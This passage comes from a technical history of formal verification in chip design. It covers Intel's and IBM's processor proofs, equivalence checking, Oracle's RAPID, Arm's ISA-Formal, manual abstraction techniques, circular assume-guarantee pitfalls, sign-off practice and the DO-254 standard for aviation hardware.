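Three of the errors therefore came from a wrong or incomplete specification and two from unfinished work. None of the completed theorems turned out to be false, and Kaivola and colleagues conclude that no error slipped through because of a failure in their method. But the method includes writing the specifications, where it failed most often. They thought that a mechanical comparison with the reference model used in simulation would probably have exposed at least two of the three faulty specifications.

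The wrong protocol is the hardest case. A proof about the execution cluster could not have found the error, because the cluster did what the protocol required. To find it, someone would have had to verify the execution and memory clusters together against the processor's published behaviour.

The execution cluster had fewer errors reach silicon than any other cluster of the Core i7. This is encouraging, since it had skipped the usual main stage of testing. The comparison is loose, though, because Kaivola and colleagues do not give the other clusters' numbers, and the clusters do different work. The execution cluster computes well-defined functions in fixed-length pipelines, while the out-of-order and memory clusters handle long chains of interacting events, in which errors are harder to find by any method.

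### Four ways of using formal verification

From this experience Kaivola and colleagues distinguish four ways in which a company can use formal verification:

- Verify the underlying algorithm before anyone has written the RTL.
- Add proofs as an extra layer on top of full simulation.
- Divide the work on one part of the design between proof and simulation.
- Replace simulation with proof as the main check.

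Simulation cannot start until there is code to run, so verifying algorithms early does not compete with it. Before then, the only other check is for engineers to review the algorithm by reading it. Intel's first attempts at early verification had gone well.

Most of Intel's earlier proofs were done in addition to testing, and Kaivola and colleagues argue that this brings a poor return. Good testers find most of the errors and get most of the credit, leaving only a few errors in extreme corners of the design. A small amount of formal verification will not reach those corners and so finds nothing new, while a thorough effort finds a few errors at great expense. Managers see a low return either way. Intel had already run into the problem, and one of its slides describes formal verification as "of no interest" on RTL that other methods have already cleaned (Intel 2001).

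The Pentium 4 supports part of this argument, since Bentley estimated that only about 20 of its thousands of logic bugs would have escaped every other check. But he thought that two of those could each have led to a recall, so a count of errors understates the value of the proofs. Intel acted on much the same view, using the extra layer mainly where an escaped bug would be visible and costly enough to justify the effort.

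Dividing one part of the design between proof and simulation saves little or no simulation. Coverage-driven testing relies on tests for the listed situations to reach unlisted ones as well. Testers have no other way of reaching the unlisted ones, so they still have to simulate the listed situations that a proof already covers.

Kaivola and colleagues think proof can replace simulation in part of a design under four conditions. The proofs must cover parts of the design as large as those the testers handle, and must check everything that simulation would. They must connect with the simulation that continues elsewhere, as the assumption checkers did. They must also give quick feedback as the design changes.

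Formal verification is often slow, since a team that first has to solve a research problem cannot keep to a schedule. Intel therefore kept a stock of "recipes", strategies that had already worked for a class of circuits, such as the case split for adders. An engineer could pick a recipe or warn early that a task was of unknown difficulty. Reusable proof code also mattered, because testers usually inherit tests from earlier projects and a formal team starting from nothing is behind from the first day. Kaivola and colleagues say that where recipes and reusable code exist, formal verification takes about as much effort as thorough coverage-driven testing. They do not recommend replacing testing everywhere, and in their view the choice depends on how much risk a project will tolerate.

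### POWER7: proof plans in the hands of the simulation teams

IBM's POWER7 had 1.2 billion transistors and up to eight cores, each running four threads, and a system could link up to 32 chips. After analysing the bugs on earlier projects, IBM set out to use formal verification much more extensively so that fewer errors would reach silicon. Paruthi reports that the programme found hundreds of bugs, many of which would have been extremely difficult to find by traditional methods.

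On earlier POWER processors, a separate group of specialists planned and ran the model checking. The specialists worked closely with designers but had little contact with the simulation teams, who tested larger parts of the chip. For POWER7, IBM made each unit's verification team also responsible for its formal plan. These teams knew where their tests were weak and could redirect the proofs as the project went on. Specialists still did the deepest work, on blocks that were complex, hard to test or known for late bugs on earlier chips. Designers, architects, verification engineers and formal experts reviewed the properties and assumptions together.

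This was practical because IBM's engineers wrote assertions and coverage events into the RTL in a form that the company's simulators, hardware accelerators and model checkers could all read. A designer's assertion could therefore serve as a property to prove, and an assumption made for a proof could be checked in simulation. When a model checker showed that a coverage event was unreachable, testers stopped trying to trigger it.

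Many designers ran the model checker on their own code before submitting it. This shortened the cycle of submitting RTL, seeing a simulation fail days later and submitting a correction. Simulation teams used model checking to fill gaps in their plans, for example on the network that carries debugging information across the chip, which needs a very large number of test patterns in simulation but is easy for a model checker.

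The POWER7 work covered every level of the design:

- Blocks: engineers checked queues, error-correcting codes, arbiters and the logic that chooses which cache entry to replace. Blocks are small enough for full proofs, but the signals between them change often and have little documentation, so the assumptions are laborious to write.
- Units: the interfaces are more stable and better documented. The largest proofs compared the complete floating-point datapath with a reference model.
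- A whole core or the memory system: engineers removed the logic that did not matter for a given property and looked for hangs, starvation and violations of bus protocols.
- Chips and systems of several chips: engineers analysed deadlock and cache coherence with separate, simplified models and with mathematical arguments by hand.

IBM's proofs about individual blocks applied to the circuit it built because they covered the RTL, whereas its top-level proofs used a simplified model and could show only that the plan was sound, not that the RTL followed it. IBM used the top-level results to write better checks for simulating the RTL. It also used sequential equivalence checking to confirm that late changes to the RTL had not altered its behaviour.

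IBM mostly mixed proof and simulation on POWER7, which Kaivola and colleagues thought would save little testing. Paruthi's account partly supports this view. IBM relied heavily or entirely on proof for some logic, such as arithmetic datapaths and arbiters, but he lists moving more logic out of simulation altogether, to avoid duplicate work, as a plan for future projects. The gains he reports for POWER7 are bugs found, faster debugging and less waiting for designers, which are consistent with Intel's argument.

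### Reproducing failures from the laboratory

IBM also used proof to investigate failures in the first manufactured chips. Such failures usually require many events to coincide, since simulation would otherwise have found them before tape-out. Engineers can see the symptom, such as a hang, but very few of the signals that led to it. To reproduce the failure in a simulation of the whole core, they have to find a program that makes the same events coincide deep inside the chip.

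A model checker can start much closer to the fault. The engineers first work out roughly which block is responsible and what went wrong there. They write a property that forbids the bad event and run the model checker on that block alone. The tool can set the block's inputs directly to any combination that the assumptions allow, without finding a program that produces them. A counterexample gives the engineers a short sequence of steps to follow signal by signal. They then correct the RTL and check the same property again. A proof shows that the correction removes every route to the failure, whereas repeating a test would check only one.

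The counterexample may differ from the sequence that occurred in the laboratory, and wrong assumptions about the inputs could produce one that the chip can never follow. The method also depends on people having narrowed down the fault first. Still, Ludden (2010) reports in *Mainline Functional Verification of IBM's POWER7 Processor Core* that it was often faster than reproducing the fault in simulation, and it helped engineers find the root cause. Engineers could reuse the block-level properties and assumptions from before tape-out, so work on a proof could be useful later even if it had found no bug at the time.

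### What the two companies measured

Intel and IBM kept score differently, and neither published the figures that the other did.

| | Intel, Core i7 execution cluster | IBM, POWER7 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found by formal verification | No total | "Hundreds" |
| Errors missed | Three in silicon, two in full-chip simulation | No total |
| Effort | About 20 person-years | No figure |
| Main evidence of success | Fewest errors in silicon of any cluster | Many bugs that other methods would hardly have found |

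Intel's figures show which errors got past the proofs, which is closer to what a customer cares about. But they include only errors that Intel had to fix before production, and a detection rate can't be calculated without the number found earlier. IBM's figure shows that the model checkers found hundreds of errors, but not how many they missed or how many of those simulation would have found a few weeks later.

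Neither company had a comparison group, so neither can show how many errors would have reached silicon without the proofs. Intel's nearest comparisons were the other clusters, which have different functions, and earlier execution clusters, which had formal verification too. IBM could compare POWER7 with POWER6, but too much else had changed. Each core ran four threads instead of two, and the planned schedule was about a year shorter. Ludden also describes a hardware accelerator 20 times as fast as its predecessor and a new test plan tied to coverage data. If POWER7 had fewer errors in silicon than POWER6, any of these changes could have contributed.

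A later Intel project came closer to a direct comparison of verification methods. Intel turned to symbolic trajectory evaluation (STE) because it had completely redesigned the floating-point unit of its graphics processors and had little time to verify it, according to Kirankumar, Gupta and Ghughal (2012), in *Symbolic Trajectory Evaluation*. Several teams looked for errors in the same unit, and Kiran Kumar, Gupta and Ghughal (2013) gave the results in a talk, *STE*. STE found 169 of the 234 errors in the RTL, or 72%. Three kinds of simulation found 44, 11 and 6, and a commercial formal tool found 4. STE also exposed about 30 mistakes in the reference model and the written specification.

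One of the errors involved two multiplications in a row. If the first was a multiply-add with a negative third operand and the second had a negative "not a number" as input, the second result had the wrong sign. A test of single instructions would not have found it.

However, the 72% figure overstates the advantage of proof. The STE proofs were ready before the RTL and before the reference model that the simulations needed, so STE was applied to new code first and found the easy errors as well as the hard ones. The same effect of order made formal verification look unproductive when it came after thorough testing.

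### Whether the approach lasted

Proof remained the main check on Intel's execution datapaths. By 2014, according to Gupta, KiranKumar and Ghughal in *Formally Verifying Graphics FPU*, it was usually the sign-off method used to decide that floating-point units were ready for manufacture. O'Leary (2016), in *Chips with Confidence*, reported that Intel applied datapath proofs to virtually all its processor and graphics designs, with tens of projects in progress at once. The specifications and scripts came to more than a million lines. Many of the proofs descended from those for the Pentium 4, and O'Leary considered the effort of verifying a design again after each change more important than the effort of verifying it once.

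Kaivola and Bar Kama (2022) state in *Timed Causal Fanin Analysis for Symbolic Circuit Simulation* that Intel had formally verified the execution datapaths of every Core processor since 2005, as well as most arithmetic units in its Atom and graphics chips. By then, the execution cluster implemented more than 5,000 microinstructions, nearly twice as many as in the Core i7.

They also describe how Intel automated the choice of which signals could stay unknown, which had taken engineers a great deal of time. A first, rough simulation discards every large formula and keeps only the signals that are definitely 0 or 1. The program then works backwards from the result, tick by tick, and uses these fixed values to drop inputs that cannot matter. If a multiplexer's selector is known to be 1, for instance, only one of its two data inputs matters. The main simulation treats every signal outside the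 remaining set as unknown.

This made a difference when Intel added arithmetic on 16-bit floating-point numbers, which lets a processor work on twice as many values at once. Division and square root used the same circuits as longer formats, and the proofs were possible only because the tool excluded the logic for those formats. The numbers were also short enough for decision diagrams to handle multiplication, which involves 11-bit mantissas, compared with 24-bit mantissas in the 32-bit format. At the growth rate that Bryant measured for multipliers, the diagrams would need about 200,000 nodes for 11 bits and 180 billion for 24.

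As a result, the team could verify every 16-bit microinstruction from input to output without breaking it into stages. The proof for the multiply-add operation, which computes a × b + c, took a couple of weeks instead of several quarters, and those for division and square root took six to eight weeks. The team found the first bug in less than a week. In another bug, the exact result of a multiply-add was smaller in magnitude than the smallest normal number by one part in 4,096. The circuit should have rounded it up to that number but returned zero.

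Multiplication, multiply-add and division in the longer formats still needed proofs in stages. These proofs require experts who know the circuit in detail, and small design changes can break them. Intel also found new uses for the method. In *Hardware Security Leak Detection by Symbolic Simulation*, Bar Kama and Kaivola (2021) used it to discover previously unknown ways a Core processor might leak data.

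Outside the datapaths, Intel's practice in 2016 was less ambitious. For ordinary RTL, O'Leary lists assertion checking, mainly with bounded model checking, which seldom gives a full proof. He attributes the difference largely to specifications, because engineers can state exactly what an adder should do but describe most other functions in English, tables and diagrams. Each block also needs a model of its surroundings, and O'Leary thought the effort of writing these models was limiting the spread of formal methods.

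## 2010–2024: Everyday use in design teams, and how large designs are cut down

Specialists wrote most of the proofs for the Pentium 4 and the Core i7. During the 2010s, chip companies tried to get ordinary designers and test engineers to use model checkers too. These engineers had to learn what to check and how to make a large design small enough for the tool.

### Where proof enters a project

A model checker needs no testbench, so engineers can use it before simulation starts. Chen, Vallabhapurapu and colleagues, in *Maximizing Formal ROI through Accelerated IP Verification Sign-off*, describe how Intel's Optane group did so in the early 2020s. Designers first delivered empty blocks with only connections and registers. Verification engineers wrote properties around these shells, and the two groups checked each feature as the designers added it. By the first project milestone they had found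 over 200 bugs in a design of more than 20 million gates. An earlier design of similar complexity and staffing, which the group had checked only by simulation, had yielded 21 bugs at the same milestone and took several more months to reach 200. This comparison is closer than most companies offer, but the group chose the earlier design itself, and the two projects may also have differed in how much RTL was ready or how buggy it was.

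Ready-made checks, which vendors call formal apps, take even less effort because the tool writes most of the properties itself. Common ones cover:

- Connections: does a signal such as an interrupt reach the right input of another block? The tool can ignore the inside of both blocks.
- Registers: does each control register respond to reads and writes as specified?
- Reachability: can any input trigger a given line of code or coverage goal?
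- State machines: can a controller try to enter two states at once? At Intel this check caught a controller that could attempt to push and pop a stack on the same tick.
- Unknown values: can a register that nobody has initialised affect an output?

Teams try to verify some blocks completely by proof. Good candidates include blocks whose functions assertions can describe fully, such as arbiters and interrupt controllers, and blocks that are risky. In *Formal verification of Macro-op cache for Arm Cortex-A77, and its successor CPU*, Agrawal explains that Arm added model checking to its other methods for the macro-op cache because it was a new and critical part of the processor. According to the talk's slides, 78% of the bugs that model checking found turned up while the RTL was first being made to work, and 12% in the last three months. The effort also exposed a deadlock risk serious enough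 for Arm to add a deadlock-avoidance mode to the hardware.

Model checkers are also useful late in a project, when simulation has stopped finding bugs or when a manufactured chip fails in the laboratory, as happened with POWER7. *Formal Verification Experiences*, by Yeung, Eslinger and Hou of the tool vendor Mentor, describes a memory controller that sometimes returned old data because it had moved a read ahead of a write. The chip failed once every two to eight hours, and simulation could not reproduce the failure. The engineers removed the memories and unrelated logic, and started the model checker from a state close to the failure instead of from reset. The tool found the bug through a different sequence of events from the one in the laboratory. More precise properties then showed that the laboratory failure was only one symptom of a wider weakness. The engineers found settings that avoided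 the weakness and confirmed with the model checker that this software fix was enough.

In such hunts, engineers often deliberately use assumptions that are too strict. A team looking for a fault in another memory controller at first disabled four of its five interfaces. Overly strict assumptions can hide real bugs but cannot create false ones, so they are reasonable when looking for bugs but dangerous in a proof.

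### Equivalence checking

Equivalence checking needs no properties, because one version of the design serves as the specification for the other. In the combinational form, the tool pairs each register in one version with a register in the other. It assumes that paired registers hold the same values, then proves that the outputs agree and that the registers still match after the next clock tick. If the two versions also match at reset, they always match. The tool examines a single tick, without searching for reachable states.

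This shortcut can cause false alarms. Take two versions of the three-bit counter from the earlier sections, one returning to 0 when `c == 5` and the other when `c >= 5`. They behave identically in use, because the counter never goes above 5. But the tool also checks the value 6, from which the first version goes to 7 and the second to 0, so it reports a mismatch.

The method also fails if the registers do not correspond. A designer may replace two registers that store `a` and `b` with one that stores `a && b`, which moves work from one clock tick to another. Sequential equivalence checking handles both cases. It starts the two versions from reset, gives them the same inputs and proves that their outputs always agree. But the tool must again reason about reachable states, this time for two designs at once.

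IBM's sequential equivalence checker became available around 2004. Paruthi describes how the POWER7 team used it late in the project, when the processor's functions were complete but designers were still changing the RTL. The engineers began with macros, the smallest pieces of the design, and worked up through units to the whole chip. Once they had proved a macro unchanged, they treated it as a black box at the next level, so no run had to handle the whole chip in detail. The black box's outputs became free inputs, identical in both versions, and its inputs became signals to compare. If designers had moved logic between macros, the engineers compared those macros together. As with IBM's other proofs, they checked every assumption in simulation. On several projects, IBM used the same process to move a design to a new manufacturing technology without rebuilding its low-level tests.

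Seger reported in 2015 that Intel ran equivalence checking on 100% of a design before tape-out, and that the tools were easy enough for every design engineer to run. No other kind of formal verification was as widely used.

Engineers can also compare RTL with an algorithm written in C or C++. Puri, Roychowdhury and Mandal, in *Pioneering Software Formal Verification Methodology for Firmware*, call this an industry standard for encryption, compression and error-correcting codes. At Intel they used the same kind of tool on the firmware that manages a processor's power, and found 13 bugs in three pieces of it. One bug occurred when the firmware subtracted the power already allocated from the total using unsigned integers, which cannot be negative. If the total was 7 and the allocation 20, the result was about 4.29 billion instead of −13, and the processor could run at full speed with no power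 budget left. Engineers testing manufactured chips found the same bug a few weeks later.

### Intel's graphics drive

In *Making Formal Property Verification Mainstream*, KiranKumar, Seligman and colleagues describe an attempt to spread model checking through Intel's graphics design team. They trained 85 engineers in two weeks and supported them on site for another four. To help the engineers start, they built a graphical program that set up the tool and wrote property templates for common parts such as arbiters and state machines. Each large part of the chip had a local expert to answer questions. Engineers added difficulty in stages, checking one arbiter first with two requesters, then with three and finally with all four.

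The drive found 82 bugs in 12 weeks, though KiranKumar and colleagues also give the total as 84 and as more than 85. One bug was in an arbiter that shared two output ports among three requesters. Requester 1 could use only port A, requester 3 only port B, and requester 2 either. If both ports were busy and then became free alternately, the arbiter gave port A to requester 2 and port B to requester 3 every time, so requester 1 waited forever. Another bug appeared only when a counter was at 2,147,549,184 and one particular input was followed by three of another.

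KiranKumar and colleagues estimated that the return on formal verification was 220 times that of simulation. For each method, they divided the number of bugs found by the share of the project's time the method used, counting engineers and machines separately. On one unit, formal verification was 138 times as efficient as simulation in engineers' time and 3,692 times as efficient in machine time. They then weighted the results by how long simulation would probably have needed to find the same bugs.

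That weighting makes the 220 hard to rely on. Some of the bugs would have taken years of random simulation to find, so a few estimates can dominate the average, and the people who made the estimates were promoting the method. The formula also has no separate entry for training. If all 85 engineers attended for the full two weeks, training alone took 170 engineer-weeks, about two for each bug. The training also served later projects, but a 12-week return should include at least part of that time.

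The bug count is stronger evidence. The drive began after simulation had passed a major milestone and its testbenches were stable, so all 82 bugs had survived a good deal of testing. Kaivola and colleagues had argued that adding proof to thorough simulation yields little for the effort. The graphics drive added proof in this way and found about one bug per trained engineer.

### Oracle's RAPID chip

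Oracle Labs designed RAPID, a chip for energy-efficient database processing, with a team that had almost no experience of formal verification. Narayan recalls in *The future of formal model checking is NOW!* that the team at first planned only to check connections between blocks. These checks worked so well that it went on to use model checking on eight units. The team used proof as the main method for some units and as a way to find bugs that simulation had missed in others.

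| Unit | Aim | Registers | Assertions | Run time (minutes) | Bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interrupt controller | Proof | 4,200 | 3,000 | 3 | 5 |
| Event counter | Proof | 5,500 | 1,500 | 5 | 15 |
| Arbiter | Proof | 75 | 60 | 120 | 2 |
| Parity error register | Proof | 350 | 150 | 2 | 8 |
| Memory controller | Proof, except its bus interface | 2,500 | 1,500 | 600 | 39 |
| Fuse controller | Bug hunt | 4,500 | 2 | 110 | 4 |
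| Memory access arbiter | Bug hunt | 6,700 | 2,000 | 600 | 6 |
| Memory system interface | Bug hunt | 9,500 | 100 | 120 | 2 |

The number of registers in a unit is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The arbiter, the smallest unit with 75 registers, took 24 times as long as the event counter, which had 5,500. The arbiter had to keep track of the order in which it had served its requesters, whereas many of the event counter's registers probably only stored settings that each property could treat separately.

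The fuse controller needed only two assertions, which stated that a read or write through one of its interfaces finishes in time. The two operations last more than 500 and more than 1,000 clock cycles, and the team doubted that the tool could search that deep. It found failures around cycle 1,000, when one request immediately followed another. After the repairs, the tool fully proved both assertions in under two hours.

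In the clock controller, random simulation found a bug in one operating mode. The engineers wrote a property that the bug violated, and the model checker proved that no other mode was affected. The team could then decide whether the bug was worth fixing.

Narayan says that one bug in the memory interface could have forced a respin. Later tests on the whole chip found no further bugs in the fully proved units. They found some in the memory controller, but only in the bus interface that the team had left to simulation. However, the team ran few of these later tests because it trusted the proofs.

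### Arm's ISA-Formal

Arm used model checking to verify how whole processors carry out instructions. Bugs often arise when instructions overlap or forward results to one another. Reid, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *End-to-End Verification of ARM Processors with ISA-Formal*, let the model checker choose any sequence of instructions and check each one as it finishes. For an addition that puts the sum of registers n and m into register d, the property is in essence

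```
add_finishing |-> after.R[d] == before.R[n] + before.R[m]
```

Here `before` and `after` are the registers as a programmer would see them just before and just after the instruction. The hardware spreads this information across its pipeline, so engineers have to write code for each processor to reconstruct it. This code was typically about 2,500 lines long, and ranged from 1,000 to 4,600.

In a trial on a processor that had already reached its first customers, checking about a dozen such properties exposed a bug in two minutes. An instruction could read its input from the wrong place if it followed a conditional instruction whose condition was false. The shortest sequence that triggered the bug was five instructions long, and those instructions had to use particular parts of the pipeline. Random testing might have taken months to produce such a sequence.

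Arm's manual for its larger processors had more than 2,500 pages, so writing properties for every instruction by hand would have been slow. Arm instead built a program that translated the manual's formal descriptions of instructions into properties, after testing those descriptions on billions of instructions. This reduced the risk of errors in the specifications, which had caused trouble on the Core i7 when engineers reused specifications from earlier projects.

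Arm used ISA-Formal on eight processors, three of them in trials, and found bugs in all eight. Floating-point and vector instructions accounted for 25% of the bugs and memory instructions for 21%. The method does not check the floating-point unit or the memory system itself, and these errors were in the logic that feeds them. Reid and colleagues give percentages but not the total number of bugs. They used bounded model checking, which covers sequences only up to a certain length. For most of the processors, they also did not prove that instructions are never lost, duplicated or reordered.

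An unfixed bug can make the tool report the same problem over and over. Reid and colleagues added an assumption to exclude each known bug, then removed the assumption once the designers had fixed that bug. This let verification continue while some bugs went unfixed for months.

### Making a design smaller by hand

Abstraction refinement, described earlier, shrinks a design automatically. Engineers can often do better by hand because they know what each part is for. Their smaller design must still allow every behaviour of the original.

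The simplest way to reduce a design is to cut a wire or remove a whole block and let the tool choose any values for the signals left without a driver. Oracle removed the contents of most blocks before it checked the connections between them. For a large memory, an engineer can keep a single arbitrarily chosen location and let reads from all others return any value.

A counter can shrink to three states: 0, 1 and "2 or more". Subtracting one from "2 or more" gives either 1 or "2 or more", and the tool considers both. In the reduced model, an event that should happen after a thousand ticks can happen after two.

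In *Sign-off with Bounded Formal Verification Proofs*, Kim, Park and colleagues from Samsung and the consultancy Oski combined such changes on the crossbar of the OpenSPARC T1, an open-source processor. The crossbar connects eight processor cores to the shared cache and stores more than 30,000 bits. They needed a bounded proof of 24 cycles to cover the interesting behaviour. The tool reached 13 cycles in two and a half hours but could not finish 14 in eight hours. They estimated that 24 would take 991 days, which looks optimistic because each of the last two completed cycles had taken about 4.5 times as long as the one before.

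They then narrowed the data buses, which allowed the tool to reach 16 cycles. They also let the internal queue's read and write positions start at any value, as long as they were equal. A queue behaves the same wherever it starts, and starting near the last slot lets the tool reach the critical cases almost at once. These two changes cut the required depth to 9 cycles, which took 149 seconds.

Another of their examples was a circuit that attaches a tag to every outgoing request and must stop when none are left. There were so many tags that the tool would need more than 1,000 cycles to use them all. The engineers replaced the tag allocator with a model that follows one arbitrary tag and records only whether it is free. The model may signal that no tags are left whenever the followed tag is in use, so the tool could check the shortage case almost immediately. The engineers also had to prove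 that the real allocator follows the model's rules.

Engineers can also divide a proof into cases, or use symmetry to check one of several identical parts. According to Codasip's *Formal verification best practices* (2023), the processor company's engineers checked a cache for corrupted data by splitting requests into those that found their data in the cache and those that did not. Checking only one bit of the data also gave full proofs.

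For larger designs, engineers write a small model of each block, prove a property of the connected models, and then prove that each real block behaves as its model allows. Chen and colleagues used this method to prove that a group of blocks with hundreds of thousands of stored bits could not deadlock. Their models reduced the relevant logic by a factor of more than 15.

### A queue of 64 words

A queue should deliver words in the order in which they arrived, without losing, duplicating or changing any. If it holds 64 words of 64 bits, it has 4,096 storage bits and about 10^1233 possible contents. An obvious check would keep a second copy of the queue and compare the outputs, but this doubles the number of bits. Darbari, in *Smart Formal for Scalable Verification*, instead follows a single word and counts the words ahead of it. A simple version looks like this:

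```
// v: any 64-bit value, constant after reset; mark: a free input
wire take  = push && mark && !marked && data_in == v;
wire leave = pop && marked && !done && ahead == 1;
always @(posedge clk)
  if (reset) begin ahead <= 0; marked <= 0; done <= 0; end
  else begin
    ahead  <= ahead + (push && !marked) - (pop && !done);
    marked <= marked || take;
    done   <= done || leave;
  end
assert property (@(posedge clk) leave |-> data_out == v);
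assert property (@(posedge clk) marked && !done |-> !empty);
```

The signal `push` means that a word enters the queue, and `pop` means that one leaves. The engineer assumes that nothing enters a full queue or leaves an empty one. Until the tool marks a word, `ahead` equals the number of words in the queue. After that, later arrivals don't change `ahead`, and each departure lowers it by one. When `ahead` is 1, the next word to leave must be the marked one. The method needs only 73 extra bits.

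The tool may choose any value for `v` and mark any arriving word with that value, so a proof covers every word. Suppose the queue loses a word when a read and a write happen on the same tick. The tool can mark the lost word when three others are ahead of it. After those three have left, `ahead` is 1, but the next word to leave is the one behind the lost word. If the tool gives that word a different value, the assertion fails. A duplicated word also shifts the words behind it, so the tool can expose the duplication by marking one of them.

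The proof can be smaller still because the queue moves data the same way whatever its value, a property that Tech Design Forum calls data independence. An engineer can check each of the 64 bit positions separately, so each proof involves only the 64 storage bits in that position, the tracking logic, and the queue's read and write positions.

Proof by induction may still fail, because the solver can start from an unreachable state in which the marked word's slot holds a different value. A helper assertion rules this out:

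```
marked && !done |-> mem[(rd + ahead - 1) % 64] == v
```

This helper assertion requires the marked word to still be in the slot given by `rd`, the next slot to be read, and the count `ahead`. When a word leaves, `rd` goes up by one and `ahead` goes down by one, so together they still give the same slot. A new word cannot overwrite that slot as long as `ahead` never exceeds the number of stored words, which needs another helper assertion. With both assertions in place, the solver can ignore the contents of the other 63 slots.

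Darbari reports that such a tracker gave full proofs for queues of up to 8,192 32-bit words. A more complicated buffer stored a varying number of packets in each slot. Without helper assertions, the tool could not prove this buffer within an hour for more than 8 slots, even with two one-bit packets in each. With them, it proved a buffer of 512 slots, each holding up to eight one-bit packets, in just over eight minutes.

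### Circular assumptions

When engineers divide a design into blocks, they usually prove properties of each block under assumptions about its neighbours. This can go wrong if the proofs for two blocks each assume the other's result. Suppose block A passes its input g to its output f, and block B passes f back to g. An engineer proves that f is always 0 by assuming that g is, and that g is always 0 by assuming that f is. Both proofs succeed, yet f and g could both be 1 for ever. *Compositional Circular Assume-Guarantee Rules* gives a similar counterexample and notes that sound versions of this circular rule need an extra condition.

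The usual condition is that the proof for A may assume g was 0 on all earlier ticks, but not on the present one, and the same applies to B. If both proofs succeed and both signals are 0 at reset, neither signal can be the first to become nonzero, so the property holds by induction. In the example, the proof for A now correctly fails, because f depends on the present value of g. If each block first stored its input in a register, both proofs would succeed and the conclusion would be true. A rule by McMillan also permits some assumptions about the present tick. The engineer orders the properties without loops, and a proof may assume a property on the present tick only if that property comes earlier in the order.

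Commercial tools do not enforce the conditions that make circular reasoning between blocks sound. *Compositional Reasoning Gotchas in Practice*, by Agarwal, Hylander and colleagues, explains that engineers usually just assert each block's own properties and assume those of its neighbours. This is mostly sound for safety properties but not for liveness properties. Two blocks may each be guaranteed to act eventually if the other does, and both still wait for ever. Induction over time cannot rule this out, because there is no first tick at which either block violated its property. Requiring each block to act within a fixed deadline, such as 20 ticks, turns the liveness property into a safety property and avoids the problem.

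A tool can wrongly report even a safety property as proved. Agarwal and colleagues describe a block that sends packets to a neighbour with an eight-entry queue. A counter in the checking code tracks the packets in the queue, and the sender is assumed never to let it exceed 8. A bug made the neighbour sometimes report removing a packet from an empty queue, so the four-bit counter wrapped round from 0 to 15 and violated the assumption on the next tick. Some tools discard any run that cannot continue without breaking an assumption, so they would discard every run that showed the bug and report the neighbour's property as proved. Restating the assumption as "if the counter is 8, the sender sends nothing" avoids this, because a counter value of 15 no longer breaks it.

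### What sign-off requires

Before a team relies on proofs for sign-off, it has to check that the properties were really tested, that the assumptions allow all legal inputs, and that any bounded proofs go deep enough.

On RAPID, several properties passed vacuously because the events that trigger them could never happen. These passes hid bugs, such as an undriven signal. Vacuous passes are harder to investigate than ordinary failures because the tool produces no counterexample. Oracle's team also stored the result of every property and treated a later run as a failure if a previously proved property was no longer proved.

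To find assumptions that are too tight, engineers ask the tool to reach events that should be possible, such as a full queue. If the tool proves that such an event is impossible, either the design has a fault or an assumption has excluded the event. Formal coverage extends this to the whole design. *Bounded proof sign off with formal coverage* describes reports that show which parts of the RTL the tool can reach under the assumptions and which parts the assertions check. Darbari's team also deliberately put bugs into the design to see whether the properties would catch them. Chen and colleagues required 100% coverage before sign-off, but still occasionally missed assumptions that were too tight until they tested the blocks together.

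The depth of a bounded proof is partly a matter of judgement. For the OpenSPARC crossbar, Kim and colleagues first found that a request needed at least 4 cycles to pass through, or 5 if it consisted of two packets. Filling all 18 places in the internal queue raised the figure to 21, and adding two-packet requests and stalls raised it to 23. They added one more cycle for safety, giving a depth of 24.

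Coverage can help confirm the estimate but can also mislead. In a second example, an on-chip network, the tool had reached all the code by cycle 20, and no counterexample appeared after cycle 19. Yet one unusual situation that the engineers considered important needed 29 cycles, so they proved the property for 31 cycles. Kim and colleagues report that they once had to revise a depth because simulation had triggered a condition they had overlooked. *The importance of complete signoff methodology for formal verification* describes another project, in which engineers signed off a depth based on discussions with the designers, then found bugs beyond it when they extended the search.

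### How large a design can be

Reported design sizes depend on whether companies count the whole design or only the part that remained in the proof. Kim and colleagues' on-chip network had 20,036 stored bits, but the deadlock check they describe covered a part with about 2,100.

| Design | Date | Stored bits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle's RAPID units | about 2014 | 75 to 9,500 | Proofs up to 5,500, bug hunts above |
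| OpenSPARC crossbar (Kim and colleagues) | 2014 | over 30,000 | Bounded proof after two abstractions |
| Packet buffer (Darbari) | late 2010s | 24,000 | Full proof in 35 minutes |
| Larger packet buffer (Darbari) | late 2010s | 140,000 | Bug found in under 40 minutes |
| Group of blocks at Intel (Chen and colleagues) | early 2020s | hundreds of thousands | No deadlock, proved on models over 15 times smaller |

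Storage buffers are easier to cut down than a processor's control logic because most of their bits are interchangeable. Seger noted in 2015 that designs were growing faster than the capacity of formal tools.

Before its large project, the Optane group had used formal verification to sign off several blocks, and no bugs had escaped from any of them, but few teams had adopted it. Chen and colleagues surveyed their engineers and found that the main obstacle was the belief that state explosion made large designs impossible to verify. The group had therefore limited formal verification to small areas. The belief was partly right, since even the group's specialists expected the tool to fail on the RTL of the whole cluster and had to write smaller models. Chen and colleagues responded with trial projects and trained more than 80 engineers. Only two of the seven people on the formal team for the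 new design had done such work before.

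## 2000–2026: Proof in hardware for aircraft, cars and nuclear plants

In the projects described so far, chip companies decided for themselves how much proof was enough, and a missed error cost them money. A hardware error in an aircraft, a car or a nuclear plant can kill people, so manufacturers in these industries also have to convince a regulator or an outside assessor. The main standards for aircraft and cars allow formal verification as evidence but do not require it.

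### What aviation regulators accept

Aircraft engineers grade each function by the worst effect its failure could have, from level A (catastrophic) to D (minor) and E (none). For custom chips and FPGAs they follow DO-254, guidance published in April 2000 by the American body RTCA and, as ED-80, by its European counterpart EUROCAE. *Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware* (2022), from the American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), recognises DO-254 for levels A to C and describes an acceptable way, though not the only one, of meeting the rules. The European equivalent, EASA's *AMC 20-152A Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware (AEH)* (2020), also lets a manufacturer choose another method if it ensures the same level of safety.

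DO-254 mainly asks for written requirements and a test or analysis for each one. Appendix B adds more for levels A and B. Miner, Carreño and colleagues (2000), in *A Case-Study Application of RTCA DO-254*, list the options it suggests. A manufacturer can design the system so that other parts mask an error, point to a long record of trouble-free service, or choose one of three kinds of analysis:

- Safety-specific analysis looks for the parts of the design where an error could cause a hazard.
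- Elemental analysis checks that the tests exercise every element of the design.
- Formal methods prove properties of the design.

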